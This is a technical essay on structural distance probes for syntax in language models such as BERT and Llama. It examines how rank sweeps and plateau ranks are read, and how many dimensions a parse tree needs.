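# Rank sweeps and accuracy–complexity frontiers in probing language models for syntax

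## Structural probes and the rank of a linear map

A structural probe tests whether the vectors inside a language model contain the grammatical structure of a sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced it in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* and fitted it to two models, ELMo and BERT. The probe is a single matrix, and the researcher sets the maximum number of dimensions it can keep. Hewitt and Manning found no further gain beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, although the models' vectors had 768 or 1,024. This result may be partly due to the probe itself, though other researchers have since taken it as a fact about how language models store syntax. Separating the two explanations requires knowing what the probe computes.

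### Word vectors and parse trees

A language model of this kind turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that list layer by layer. Earlier systems such as word2vec learned one fixed vector for each word. BERT produces what Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, call contextual embeddings, which are vectors that change with a word's context. For example, *bark* gets one vector in a sentence about dogs and another in a sentence about trees. The original BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. It learned by predicting hidden words in ordinary text, without grammatical annotation.

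Linguists often represent the grammatical structure of a sentence as a dependency tree, in which each link joins a head to a dependent, a word that modifies or completes the head. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, define it as a tree in which one word, the root, has no head, every other word has exactly one head, and a single path leads from the root to each word. Treebanks are collections of sentences paired with their trees, which serve as the correct answers in training and testing.

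The distance probe works only with tree distance, the number of links on the path between two words. It ignores the direction of the links and their labels (subject, object and so on). Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. *Store* is next to *was* in the sentence but four links away from it in the tree. *Chef* is one link from *was*, which fits the meaning, since the chef has no food.

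To test whether BERT's vectors contain such trees, researchers train a second, much smaller model to predict the trees from the vectors, and leave BERT unchanged. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this setup, in which the original model is trained once and then used only to produce vectors. If training on the treebank could change BERT's weights, BERT would learn to parse, and a good score wouldn't be evidence of what it had learned beforehand.

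Even so, a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model, as Belinkov points out. Hewitt concedes in his post that probing answers only a proxy question, "does my model encode X phenomenon in a manner extractable by my probe?" A model can also carry information that none of its later computation uses, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

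### The structural distance probe

Write hᵢ for the model's vector for word i, and m for the length of that vector. (BERT splits some words into pieces; Hewitt and Manning average the vectors of the pieces.) The probe is a matrix B with k rows and m columns. Multiplying by B turns each word vector into k numbers, and the predicted distance between two words is the squared straight-line distance between the results:

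d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ A (hᵢ − hⱼ), with A = BᵀB

A is the metric matrix. The same B has to serve for every sentence, so it cannot adapt itself to one tree at a time. For a sentence of n words with true tree distances d_T(i, j), the loss is

(1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

which is the average absolute error over all n² pairs of words. Without the division by n², long sentences would dominate the training. Hewitt and Manning added up this loss over the training sentences of the Penn Treebank, a standard English collection, and adjusted B by gradient descent for up to 40 passes through the data. They also tried the plain distance in place of the squared one, and the squared one fitted consistently better.

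The loss penalizes errors in the distance between every pair of words, including words at opposite ends of the sentence, whereas a parser only has to find each word's head.

A companion probe uses the same kind of matrix to predict a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its mapped vector, so it can recover the direction of the links.

If the distances were exact, linking every pair of words at distance 1 would recover the tree. Predicted distances are values like 0.8 or 1.7, so the probe's users instead take the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words at the smallest total distance. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, find it with Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the pairs from closest to farthest and adds each link unless it would close a loop. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020),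 in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, prove that the true distances and the undirected tree determine each other, and note that the order of the distances is enough to recover the tree. A probe can therefore recover the right tree even when most of its distances are wrong. Squaring the distances doesn't change the tree either, because it preserves their order.

Two scores are in common use. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true links that appear in the predicted tree, excluding punctuation. The distance correlation (DSpr.) is computed directly from the distances. For each word, one computes the Spearman correlation between the true and predicted distances to the other words in the sentence, which is 1 when both distances rank those words in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. Hewitt and Manning average these correlations over all sentences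 of the same length, then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

With a square B, which places no limit on rank, layer 15 of BERT-large (whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions) reached a UUAS of 82.5 and a distance correlation of 0.86. Linking each word to the next, without a model, gives 48.9 and 0.58. The best baseline, which passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, got 59.8 and 0.73. The probe can therefore recover a fair amount of tree structure without any trained contextual layer, so the evidence about the trained model is the 22.7 points of UUAS above that baseline.

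### A four-word sentence

Take *Dogs chase small cats*. *Chase* is the root, *Dogs* and *cats* depend on it, and *small* depends on *cats*. The tree has three links: Dogs–chase, chase–cats and cats–small. Suppose a toy model gives each word a vector of three numbers (all of them invented):

- Dogs: (−1, 0, 5)
- chase: (0, 0, 1)
- small: (1, 0, 3)
- cats: (1, 1, 5)

Let B have two rows, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). This B keeps the first two numbers of each vector and drops the third. *Dogs* and *small* differ by (−2, 0, 2), B turns the difference into (−2, 0), and the predicted distance is 4, where the tree distance is 3. The full distance matrix has a row and a column for each word. It is symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, so six values hold everything in it:

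| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance without B | Squared distance with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs–chase | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Dogs–small | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Dogs–cats | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| chase–small | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| chase–cats | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| small–cats | 1 | 5 | 1 |

With B, the errors are 0, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 6. The loss counts each pair in both directions, so the total is 12, and dividing by 4² gives 0.75.

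The three pairs at distance 1 (Dogs–chase, chase–small and small–cats) connect all four words, so they form the recovered tree. Dogs–chase and small–cats are correct, but chase–small replaces the true link chase–cats, so the UUAS is 2/3. The recovered tree links each word to the next one in the sentence. This kind of mistake is typical of real probes too. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the closer two words are in a sentence, the more likely a probe is to link them.

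The result is worse without B. The minimum spanning tree on the raw distances consists of Dogs–cats, chase–small and small–cats, and only one of these three links is correct. In this toy model the third number is large and unrelated to the tree, and B helps by removing it. Diego-Simón and colleagues use raw distances of this kind as a baseline to see what the fitted matrix adds.

As for the correlation, the other words in order of true distance from *Dogs* are *chase*, *cats*, *small*, and in order of predicted distance *chase*, *small*, *cats*. The Spearman correlation for that word is 0.5. (A published DSpr. would leave the sentence out, as it is one word too short.)

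### Singular values, rank and the k rows

In the example, B had two rows and could keep two dimensions. The general statement uses rank, which is easiest to understand through singular values.

A 2×2 matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's two axes. They measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in the direction it stretches most and in the perpendicular direction. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (4, 2) has singular values 5 and 0. Its second row is twice its first, so every output lies on a single line and the ellipse collapses into a segment. This matrix maps every vector along the direction (1, −2) to zero.

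Rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so the first matrix has rank 2 and the second has rank 1. This count is crude. If the last entry of the second matrix changes from 2 to 2.1, the singular values become roughly 5.04 and 0.04, and the rank rises to 2 even though the map is almost the same.

Each of the k numbers in Bh is the dot product of the word vector h with one row of B. If two word vectors differ only in a direction perpendicular to all k rows, these products are the same for both, and the probe predicts a distance of zero between them. The rows span at most k dimensions, so with k = 64 and vectors of 768 numbers, at least 704 dimensions of the model's space have no effect on any predicted distance. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, called the span of the rows the syntactic subspace. The metric matrix A has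 the same rank as B, which is at most k.

Gradient descent may settle on a matrix whose rank is below the limit, or one with many tiny singular values. The individual rows of B also have no meaning by themselves. Rotating the k outputs changes every row but none of the distances, so only the subspace and the amount of stretching within it matter.

A rank sweep trains the same probe at a series of rank limits k and plots the score against k. Adding 64 rows of zeros to a 64-row probe gives an equivalent 128-row probe, so the lowest achievable training loss cannot rise as k grows. The score on new sentences can still get worse, either through overfitting or because UUAS and the loss are different quantities. In the reported sweeps, the score climbs and then levels off. The plateau rank is the smallest limit beyond which the score no longer improves by more than a stated margin.

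### Two readings of a low plateau

On one reading, the plateau shows that the model stores syntax in a small number of dimensions, and the rank at which the plateau begins is that number. Hewitt and Manning had a reason to expect this, since a network that embeds parse trees has many other things to encode and so probably would not use its whole space for them. Chi and colleagues drew the same conclusion for multilingual BERT, writing that the syntactic subspace is a small part of its 768-dimensional representation. The thesis *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) later summarized the finding as BERT encoding syntactic information in a "fairly low-rank subspace".

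The other reading is that the method would make the curve flatten at a modest k however the model had arranged its syntax. Perhaps the trees of ordinary sentences need few dimensions, or added precision soon stops improving the score, or the treebank is too small to fit more rows usefully. Hewitt and Manning combine the two readings when they write that a larger k means a more expressive probe and also a larger fraction of the model's capacity devoted to syntax. Only the first of these follows from the definition of k. Hall Maudslay and colleagues warned more generally that unfamiliar ways of measuring can obscure whether an insight concerns the representation or "the tool of measurement itself".

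A related experiment suggests that this worry is serious. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) trained a similar matrix to separate the senses of ambiguous words and compared it with random matrices of the same shape. When they reduced the dimensions from 768 to 128, the trained matrix's accuracy fell only from 71.26% to 71.21%, which they saw as support for the idea that word senses occupy a lower-dimensional space. But accuracy with the random matrix also fell little, from 70.74% to 69.56%, even though a random matrix cannot locate a special subspace. Most of the stability can therefore be explained without assuming that word senses are stored compactly. At 16 dimensions the gap was wider (65.34% against 61.01%), so training does find a better subspace than chance when few dimensions are available. These results concern word senses, and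 syntax trees may behave differently.

The plateau has since become a default setting. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, fix k at 64 and cite Hewitt and Manning for the choice. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, use 64 rows for 13 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, the largest about 80 times the size of BERT-large. On the first reading, using 64 means assuming that syntax takes up no more dimensions in these models than it did in BERT. On the second, 64 is a convenient setting, and harmless as long as nobody takes it to be the size of something in the model.

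## What rank sweeps have found

Since 2019, researchers have swept the rank of distance probes on models from ELMo to Llama-3.1. In most of these sweeps, the useful rank was between 32 and 128, although the models' vectors range from 768 to 4,096 dimensions. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the studies used different probes and different criteria for when accuracy had leveled off.

### How a sweep is run

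The researcher first picks the layer of the model where tree recovery is best, usually one near the middle. They then train a separate matrix B for each rank limit k, using the same sentences, loss and optimizer settings, and score it on held-out sentences. Each rank limit is usually double the previous one. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) used nine ranks from 1 to 256. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022), in *AST-Probe*, a study of program code, used seven from 8 to 512.

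The rules for slowing or stopping training also matter, because they limit overfitting and so can keep accuracy level at high ranks where it would otherwise fall. Hewitt and Manning computed the loss on a development set after every pass through the training data. If the loss had not reached a new minimum, they reset the optimizer and divided its learning rate by ten. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado stopped training after five passes without improvement.

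Fixing everything but k makes the comparison clean but not quite neutral. A learning rate that suits 64 rows may not suit 768, and a badly trained large probe would make the curve level off early. The choice of layer can also favour one rank. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado found each model's best layer with a 128-dimensional probe and then ran the sweep at that layer, which gives 128 a small advantage.

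### ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning plotted UUAS against the rank limit k for ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large on the Penn Treebank. With no limit on rank, the models' best scores are 77.0, 79.8 and 82.5. The curves level off at about the same k. Hewitt and Manning noted "with curiosity" that all three models seemed to need about the same rank, but left the explanation to future work. The required rank may depend on the trees, which are the same for all three models.

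However, these three models are a poor test of whether the required rank depends on width. BERT-base has 768 dimensions and the other two have 1,024. If a model always needed a rank of one twelfth of its width, BERT-base would need 64 dimensions and the others about 85. In a sweep that doubles the rank at each step, 64 would be enough for BERT-base and 128 for the others, which matches the "64 or 128" that Hewitt and Manning reported. Their result therefore fits a constant share of the width as well as it fits a constant rank.

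Chi and colleagues repeated the sweep at layer 7 of multilingual BERT, using treebanks in several languages, and saw no further gain beyond a rank of approximately 64 or 128. Across all 11 languages in their study, UUAS ranges from 66.3 for Chinese to 83.7 for Czech. Their sweep extends the result to other languages and another annotation scheme, but the model has the same width as BERT-base and the probe is the same. They used only 32 dimensions to visualize the subspace, partly to filter out more non-syntactic information, so they evidently did not treat 64 as a sharp boundary.

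*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) compared the ordinary probe with one that measures distances in a curved space, which has more room for a branching tree. At layer 7 of BERT-base, the curved probe reached a UUAS of 83.7 with 64 dimensions, against 79.8 for the ordinary probe. Both did best at around rank 64, similar to the previous result, and the curved probe's advantage was largest at low ranks. Chen and colleagues suggested that BERT might have an "intrinsic syntactic subspace" of about 64 dimensions. But if changing the distance function can raise accuracy this much at low ranks, then how steeply accuracy climbs with rank depends partly on the probe.

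### Llama and the polar probe

Llama-2-7B, a much wider model whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, gives a better test of the width question. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) ran a sweep on it in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. Like the structural probe, their polar probe uses the distance between two mapped word vectors to predict whether the words are linked. It also uses the direction from one vector to the other to predict the type of link (subject, object and so on) and which word is the head.

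The polar probe is still a single matrix B, but it has a second term in its loss. Take two links from the treebank, and let s and s′ be the differences between the word vectors at their ends. The second term is

( cos(Bs, Bs′) − t )², where t = 1 if the links have the same type and t = 0 if not

averaged over many pairs of links. It is smallest when links of the same type point the same way and links of different types are at right angles. To label a new link, the probe compares its direction with the average direction of each type and takes the closest match. The sign of the cosine then shows which word is the head.

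Diego-Simón and colleagues trained this probe on 11,827 English sentences from web text and varied k at a middle layer. Performance peaked at around 128 dimensions, as measured by UUAS, link-type accuracy and the labelled attachment score, which counts a link as correct only if its head and type are both right. This peak is good evidence that the required rank does not grow in proportion to width, because proportional growth would require roughly 340 to 680 dimensions in Llama-2, up from 64 to 128 in BERT-base.

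This result is weaker evidence about how many dimensions Llama-2 itself uses for syntax. The second term of the loss penalizes any two types of link whose directions are not perpendicular, and a space of k dimensions has at most k mutually perpendicular directions. The treebank distinguishes a few dozen types, so a probe that fully satisfied this term would need a few dozen dimensions whatever model it was fitted to. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that even a circle, with two dimensions, can separate many types, but that applies to a classifier that reads off angles, not to a probe that minimizes their loss.

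The newest of these sweeps tests for meaning rather than syntax. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B short descriptions of five kinds of structure, including family trees, metro maps and objects on a grid. They fitted polar probes with ranks from 2 to 1,024. Across the five kinds, about 32 dimensions were enough to achieve most of the score.

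One of the five was a set of variables in order of size (*x is greater than z*, and so on), which amounts to points on a line. Its score for the type of relation peaked at 2 dimensions, the lowest rank on the grid, so a single dimension might have done as well. The simplest structure therefore needed the lowest rank, in the same model and with the same kind of probe, as one would expect if the structure being recovered sets the rank.

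### Plateaus and peaks

Hewitt and Manning describe a plateau, where adding rows to the probe matrix stops improving accuracy. In Llama-2, accuracy peaks and then falls as rows are added. A larger probe can always match a smaller one by setting its extra rows to zero, so a decline must come from the training or from a constraint on the probe.

Overfitting is the most likely cause of the decline after the Llama-2 sweep peaks at 128 rows. At that rank, B has 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 entries, and a square B would have nearly 17 million. The BERT-base sweep ends at about the size where the Llama-2 sweep peaks, because a square B for BERT-base has only 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. The BERT-base probe also has more than three times as many training sentences, which come from the Penn Treebank. BERT-base might show a plateau simply because its probe never gets large enough to overfit badly.

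If overfitting causes the decline, the training loss should keep falling as k grows while the score on new sentences gets worse, and the peak should move to a higher k with a larger treebank. If the training loss also rises, the optimizer has failed to find a solution as good as the smaller probe's, even though the larger probe can represent that same solution.

*AST-Probe* shows how a constraint can produce a peak. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado looked for abstract syntax trees, which describe the grammatical structure of program code, in five models with 768-dimensional vectors. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, their probe predicts how far up the tree the two branches meet. Only the order of these heights matters for rebuilding the tree. They trained the probe on 20,000 code snippets in each of Python, JavaScript and Go, and scored it by F1, which combines the share of predicted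 tree parts that are right with the share of true parts that the probe finds. For Python, the best model reached 0.75, compared with 0.37 for a version of CodeBERT with random weights above its embedding layer.

The F1 curves were bell-shaped for all models and languages, and the study estimates that the syntactic subspace has 64 to 128 dimensions. F1 falls at high ranks because the probe's loss pushes the rows of B to be perpendicular and of length one, so B can drop a direction entirely but cannot shrink it. At k = 768, such a matrix only rotates the space, leaving every distance unchanged. In the four-word example above, a three-row B of this kind would bring back the large, irrelevant third number, and the UUAS would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. An ordinary structural probe could avoid this by giving that number a weight of zero.

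Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado give this explanation, but they also conclude that the models use only a small part of their space for syntax. The peak doesn't establish that, because directions beyond it may still carry some syntax. It marks the point where the next direction adds more irrelevant variation than useful information about the tree. One of the five models, RoBERTa, was trained on natural-language text rather than a collection of code, yet it reached an F1 of 0.68 on Python, and its best dimension fell in the same range. That training is unlikely to have produced a subspace reserved for Python's grammar, so the trees and the probe probably explain much of the shared range.

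| Sweep | Model (width) | Structure | Reported result | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | ELMo, BERT-large (1,024), BERT-base (768) | English sentences | No gain beyond 64 or 128 | 6–17% |
| Chi and colleagues | Multilingual BERT (768) | Sentences in several languages | No gain beyond about 64 or 128 | 8–17% |
| Chen and colleagues | BERT-base (768) | English sentences | Best at about 64 | 8% |
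| Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado | Five models (768) | Program code | Peak at 64 to 128 | 8–17% |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Llama-2-7B (4,096) | English sentences with link types | Peak at about 128 | 3% |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (4,096) | Relations described in text | Most of the score by about 32 | 0.8% |

### Reading a plateau rank off a curve

The results in the table follow different standards. "No further gain" is much stricter than "most of the score", and none of the six comes with a stated margin. To see how much this matters, take an invented sweep with typical diminishing returns:

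| k | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUAS | 60.0 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 81.5 |

If S(k) is the score at rank limit k and δ is the margin, the plateau rank is the smallest k on the grid for which S(k′) − S(k) ≤ δ at every larger k′. The plateau rank of this curve is 256 with a margin of half a point, 128 with one point, 64 with three points and 32 with six. The probe has 93% of its best score at k = 32, so one author could truthfully report that 32 dimensions capture most of the performance while another reported gains up to 256.

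The rank selected depends on the rule as well as the margin. Stopping at the first doubling that gains less than two points gives 64, because going from 64 to 128 adds only 1.5. The definition above gives 128 with a two-point margin, because the best score on the curve is 2.5 points above the score at 64. The two rules can differ because several gains smaller than the margin can add up to more than the margin.

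A coarse grid makes the plateau rank even less precise. If the sweep doubles the rank at each step and gives a plateau rank of 128, the true value could be anything from 65 to 128. Two models whose true values differ by almost a factor of two can therefore get the same result. With only 16, 64 and 256 on the grid, the invented curve has a plateau rank of 256 at a one-point margin, twice the value from the full grid. Ending the grid early can lower the plateau rank. If the sweep stopped at 128, a two-point margin would give 64, because the later gains would be missing.

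The scale of the horizontal axis affects whether scores seem to plateau. If a score rises by two points with every doubling from k = 1 to k = 1,024, it forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. On a linear axis, half of the total rise happens in the first 3% of the width and the last half of the axis adds only two points, which most people would call a plateau. However, a logarithmic axis squeezes the high ranks together, so a long decline between 256 and 1,024 takes up just two steps.

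Scores also vary slightly by chance, because training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is half a point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which is as large as the whole gain from rank 128 to 256 in the invented sweep. It would take about four runs at each rank for that gain to equal two standard errors. Picking the rank with the highest score is especially unreliable, because noise will make one rank score highest even where the true curve is flat.

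Hewitt and Manning do not report how much their scores vary between seeds. For comparison, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained another kind of syntax probe with three seeds on two versions of the model Gemma-4 E4B and got accuracies of 0.569 ± 0.064 and 0.660 ± 0.052. A distance probe trained on a large treebank may well vary less, but a spread of five or six points would hide any difference between rank 64 and rank 128.

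### Rank 64 in newer models

Later work has often simplified the result. The thesis *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* describes BERT's performance as rising until the rank approaches 64 and not increasing after that, but does not mention 128. Vigneaux and colleagues use the same rank of 64 for GPT-J-6B, where it is 1.6% of the width. They fit a single probe at each point in the network, so the variation between seeds can't be estimated from their results.

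Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, appears to be the most recent model with a published rank sweep for sentence syntax. Newer studies offer less direct evidence. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared the structural probe with a higher-capacity variant across many models, using sentences from BLiMP, a grammar test. It found that the two probes' scores were strongly correlated and concluded that the extra dimensions are not critical. The correlation is limited evidence for that conclusion, because it would be just as strong if the larger probe scored three points higher on every model.

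In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fitted distance probes of only 2 to 5 dimensions to models that were finding paths through small binary trees. They first reduced the models' vectors to their 10 principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Keeping more components improved the probes, so they present 10 as a convenient setting and do not claim that it captures the whole signal. This doesn't contradict the low plateaus elsewhere, because principal components are chosen for their variance, without regard to the trees, whereas a B with 10 rows can be fitted to any 10 directions in the entire space.

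The choice of 64 rows for probing sentence syntax in current models rests mostly on the BERT results. Chen and Chin's 13 probes, each with 64 rows, reach a best UUAS of between 0.56 and 0.67 on English web text, well below BERT-base's 0.80 on the Penn Treebank. The gap may come from the treebank, or from models that process text only from left to right, so a word's vector can't reflect the words after it. Sixty-four rows may also be too few for some of these models. Chen and Chin compare conditions within the same probe, so their conclusions don't depend on its overall score, but comparing the models with BERT would require running the sweep again.

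## How many dimensions a parse tree needs

Representing every distance in a parse tree of n words exactly takes n − 1 dimensions. Approximate distances take fewer, and how many fewer depends on the tree's shape. Both facts hold for any language model, so they could make a rank sweep level off regardless of where the model represents syntax. This is an inference, because the works that prove these facts do not discuss rank sweeps.

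### One direction for each link

Coenen and colleagues show how to place the words of a tree so that squared distances equal tree distances. The root goes at the origin, and each link gets its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others. A word's position is the sum of the vectors on its path from the root. Subtracting one word's position from another's cancels the vectors their paths share. If the words are m links apart, this leaves a sum of m perpendicular unit vectors, some with a minus sign, and by Pythagoras its squared length is m.

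The parse tree of *Dogs chase small cats* has three links, so it fits into three dimensions. *Chase* goes at (0, 0, 0), *Dogs* at (1, 0, 0), *cats* at (0, 1, 0) and *small* at (0, 1, 1). *Dogs* and *small* differ by (1, −1, −1), so their squared distance is 3, which is the number of links between them in the tree.

This would be impossible for most trees if the distances were plain rather than squared. If a word has three neighbours, any two of them are at distance 2 from each other and 1 from the word, so the word must lie halfway between them. But only one point lies opposite the first neighbour, so the second and third would have to be at the same point. Google PAIR points out in a note accompanying the paper that every tree with a branch contains this configuration.

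No other arrangement can save a dimension. Take any two links, a–b and c–d, named so that the path runs a, b, …, c, d, and let r be the number of links from b to c (zero if they are the same word). For any four points,

(b − a)·(d − c) = ½ ( ‖a − d‖² + ‖b − c‖² − ‖a − c‖² − ‖b − d‖² )

If squared distances equal tree distances, the right-hand side is ½ ( (r + 2) + r − (r + 1) − (r + 1) ) = 0, so any two links are perpendicular. A tree of n words has n − 1 links, and n − 1 perpendicular vectors need n − 1 dimensions. The two-row B in the earlier example therefore could not have reached a loss of zero on that sentence, whatever the word vectors were. Once a single tree has n − 1 dimensions, extra dimensions cannot make its distances more accurate.

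Real probes are far from exact. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to BERT-large and measured the average squared length of each type of link. These averages should all be 1, but they ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5. The relevant question for a rank sweep is therefore how well fewer dimensions can approximate the tree.

### What fewer dimensions keep

The centred Gram matrix G is the n × n matrix of dot products between the points of the exact arrangement, after they are shifted so that their average is the origin. Each eigenvalue of G measures how far the points spread along one axis. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the tree distances over all pairs of words, divided by n. Projecting the points onto the k axes with the largest eigenvalues keeps a share of the total squared distance equal to those k eigenvalues' share of the sum of all eigenvalues. No other projection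 to k dimensions keeps more.

The eigenvalues come from the tree's Laplacian L, a matrix with each word's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for every linked pair and 0 elsewhere. The connection runs through electrical circuits. Replace every link with a one-ohm resistor. The effective resistance between two words is the voltage that drives one ampere from one to the other. A tree has only one path between them, the resistors on it are in series, and so the effective resistance equals the number of links. Devriendt (2020), in *Effective resistance is more than distance*, reviews the general formula for it:

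ωᵢⱼ = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ L⁺ (eᵢ − eⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L, which inverts every nonzero eigenvalue and keeps the zero eigenvalue at zero. The same expression with G in place of L⁺ gives the squared distance between words i and j. The rows of both matrices sum to zero, and only one such matrix fits a given set of squared distances, so G = L⁺. If the nonzero eigenvalues of the Laplacian are μ₁, μ₂, …, then those of G are 1/μ₁, 1/μ₂, ….

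In a chain of n words, each word links to the next. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the Laplacian eigenvalues of a chain as 2 − 2cos(πj/n), for j from 0 to n − 1. For a chain of 20 words, the three largest eigenvalues of G are 40.6, 10.2 and 4.6. The 19 nonzero eigenvalues of G add up to 66.5, so three dimensions hold about 83% of the total.

In a star, one word links to the other 19. The nonzero eigenvalues of its Laplacian are 1, which occurs eighteen times, and 20, which occurs once. The nonzero eigenvalues of G are therefore eighteen ones and one 0.05, which add up to 18.05. Three dimensions hold at most about 17% of that total. The outer words are all equally far apart, so the eighteen directions that separate them are equally useful.

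| Dimensions kept | Chain of 20 words | Star of 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |
| 6 | 92% | 33% |
| 9 | 95% | 50% |
| 17 | 99% | 94% |
| 19 | 100% | 100% |

Caravelli (2025) notes in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* that, among trees of a given size, the chain has the largest total resistance and the star the smallest (1,330 and 361 for 20 words). Real parse trees fall in between.

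The number of dimensions a star needs to keep a given share of the distances grows in proportion to its length, while a chain needs hardly any more as it gets longer. At 50 words, three dimensions still hold 83% of the total in a chain but only 6% in a star.

These percentages are not probe scores, because the loss counts absolute errors and a probe can stretch the axes it keeps to make up for lost distance.

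### Recovering links takes less than recovering distances

If the 20 words of the chain are one unit apart on a line, the squared distances from the first word are 1, 4, 9 and so on, while the tree distances are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Most of the squared distances are much too large, but they are in the right order. A single dimension therefore gives a UUAS of 100 and a distance correlation of 1 for a tree that needs 19 dimensions to be represented exactly.

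The star is slightly harder. Its minimum spanning tree is correct if every outer word is closer to the centre than to any other outer word, which requires the directions from the centre to be more than 60 degrees apart. At most five such directions fit in a plane and 12 in three-dimensional space, but four dimensions are enough for all 19 outer words.

Most parse trees need even fewer dimensions. In *How Close is a Tree to a Euclidean Minimum Spanning Tree?*, Antić, Glišić and colleagues (2026) study drawings of a tree in the plane where the minimum spanning tree of the nodes is the tree itself. They describe an older algorithm by Monma and Suri that produces such a drawing for every tree in which no node has more than five neighbours. Some trees with six-neighbour nodes also have one, but no tree with a seven-neighbour node does. Few words have more than five neighbours in a parse tree,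 so two dimensions would be enough to recover all the links of most sentences, if each sentence is drawn separately.

A trained probe won't get near this minimum. In Monma and Suri's drawing, the links shrink with depth, and those between the second and third levels are about 3,000 times shorter than those at the root. A little noise in the word vectors would obscure the shorter ones. The probe's loss also pulls every link towards a length of 1, which rules out such an arrangement.

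In practice, too, a probe's links can improve while its distances get worse. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) tested a distance function that levels off as words move apart, so it can't represent long tree distances. On multilingual BERT, it raised UUAS in all six languages tested, but the distance correlation fell in three of them. In English, one of the three, the correlation fell from 0.738 to 0.721 while UUAS rose from 58.0 to 62.8. In a rank sweep, UUAS could therefore level off at a rank where the distances could still improve.

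### One matrix for every sentence

So far each tree has had its own space, but a probe has to use the same B for the whole treebank, which raises the required rank. If every link in every sentence had its own direction, 40 sentences of 20 words would take up 760 of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, and a probe fitted to those sentences would be useless on new ones. Probes do work on new sentences, so the model must reuse directions across sentences.

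In principle, 49 dimensions are enough to represent the parse tree of any sentence of up to 50 words exactly. The model would have to give each link in the tree a direction perpendicular to those of all the other links, which means taking the whole sentence into account.

A simpler scheme uses one direction for each type of link, so the difference between two mapped word vectors would encode their grammatical relation. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), following Chi and colleagues, describes this as a possible explanation of the probe's success. The polar probe offers some support, since Diego-Simón and colleagues found that it laid out dependency trees consistently across short sentences, sentences with a relative clause and long nested sentences.

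A few dozen dimensions would be enough to give each of a few dozen relation types its own direction, but some distances between words would be wrong. In *small grey cats*, both adjectives have the same relation to *cats*. Adding the same vector to *cats* for each adjective would put *small* and *grey* at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree. Separating them requires directions beyond the one for their type.

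Coenen and colleagues also consider links with random directions. Each link gets a random vector in d dimensions, with an average squared length of 1. Random vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so the model would not have to coordinate them. For two words m links apart, the squared distance has mean m and standard deviation m√(2/d). (The paper prints √(m/2k) for the standard deviation, which does not follow from its own definitions.)

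The same assumptions give the chance of a mistake in the tree. For three words on a path a–b–c, with link vectors v₁ and v₂, the spanning tree misses a true link if c is closer to a than b is, that is, if ‖v₁ + v₂‖ < ‖v₁‖. The probability of this equals the probability that a Student's t variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds √d/2.

| Dimensions d | Standard deviation, as a share of the distance | Chance that c lands closer to a than b does |
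|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 10% |
| 16 | 35% | 3% |
| 32 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 18% | under 0.01% |
| 128 | 13% | under 0.0001% |

By 64 dimensions, these mistakes have almost disappeared. The distances keep getting more accurate, but slowly, because halving their error takes four times as many dimensions.

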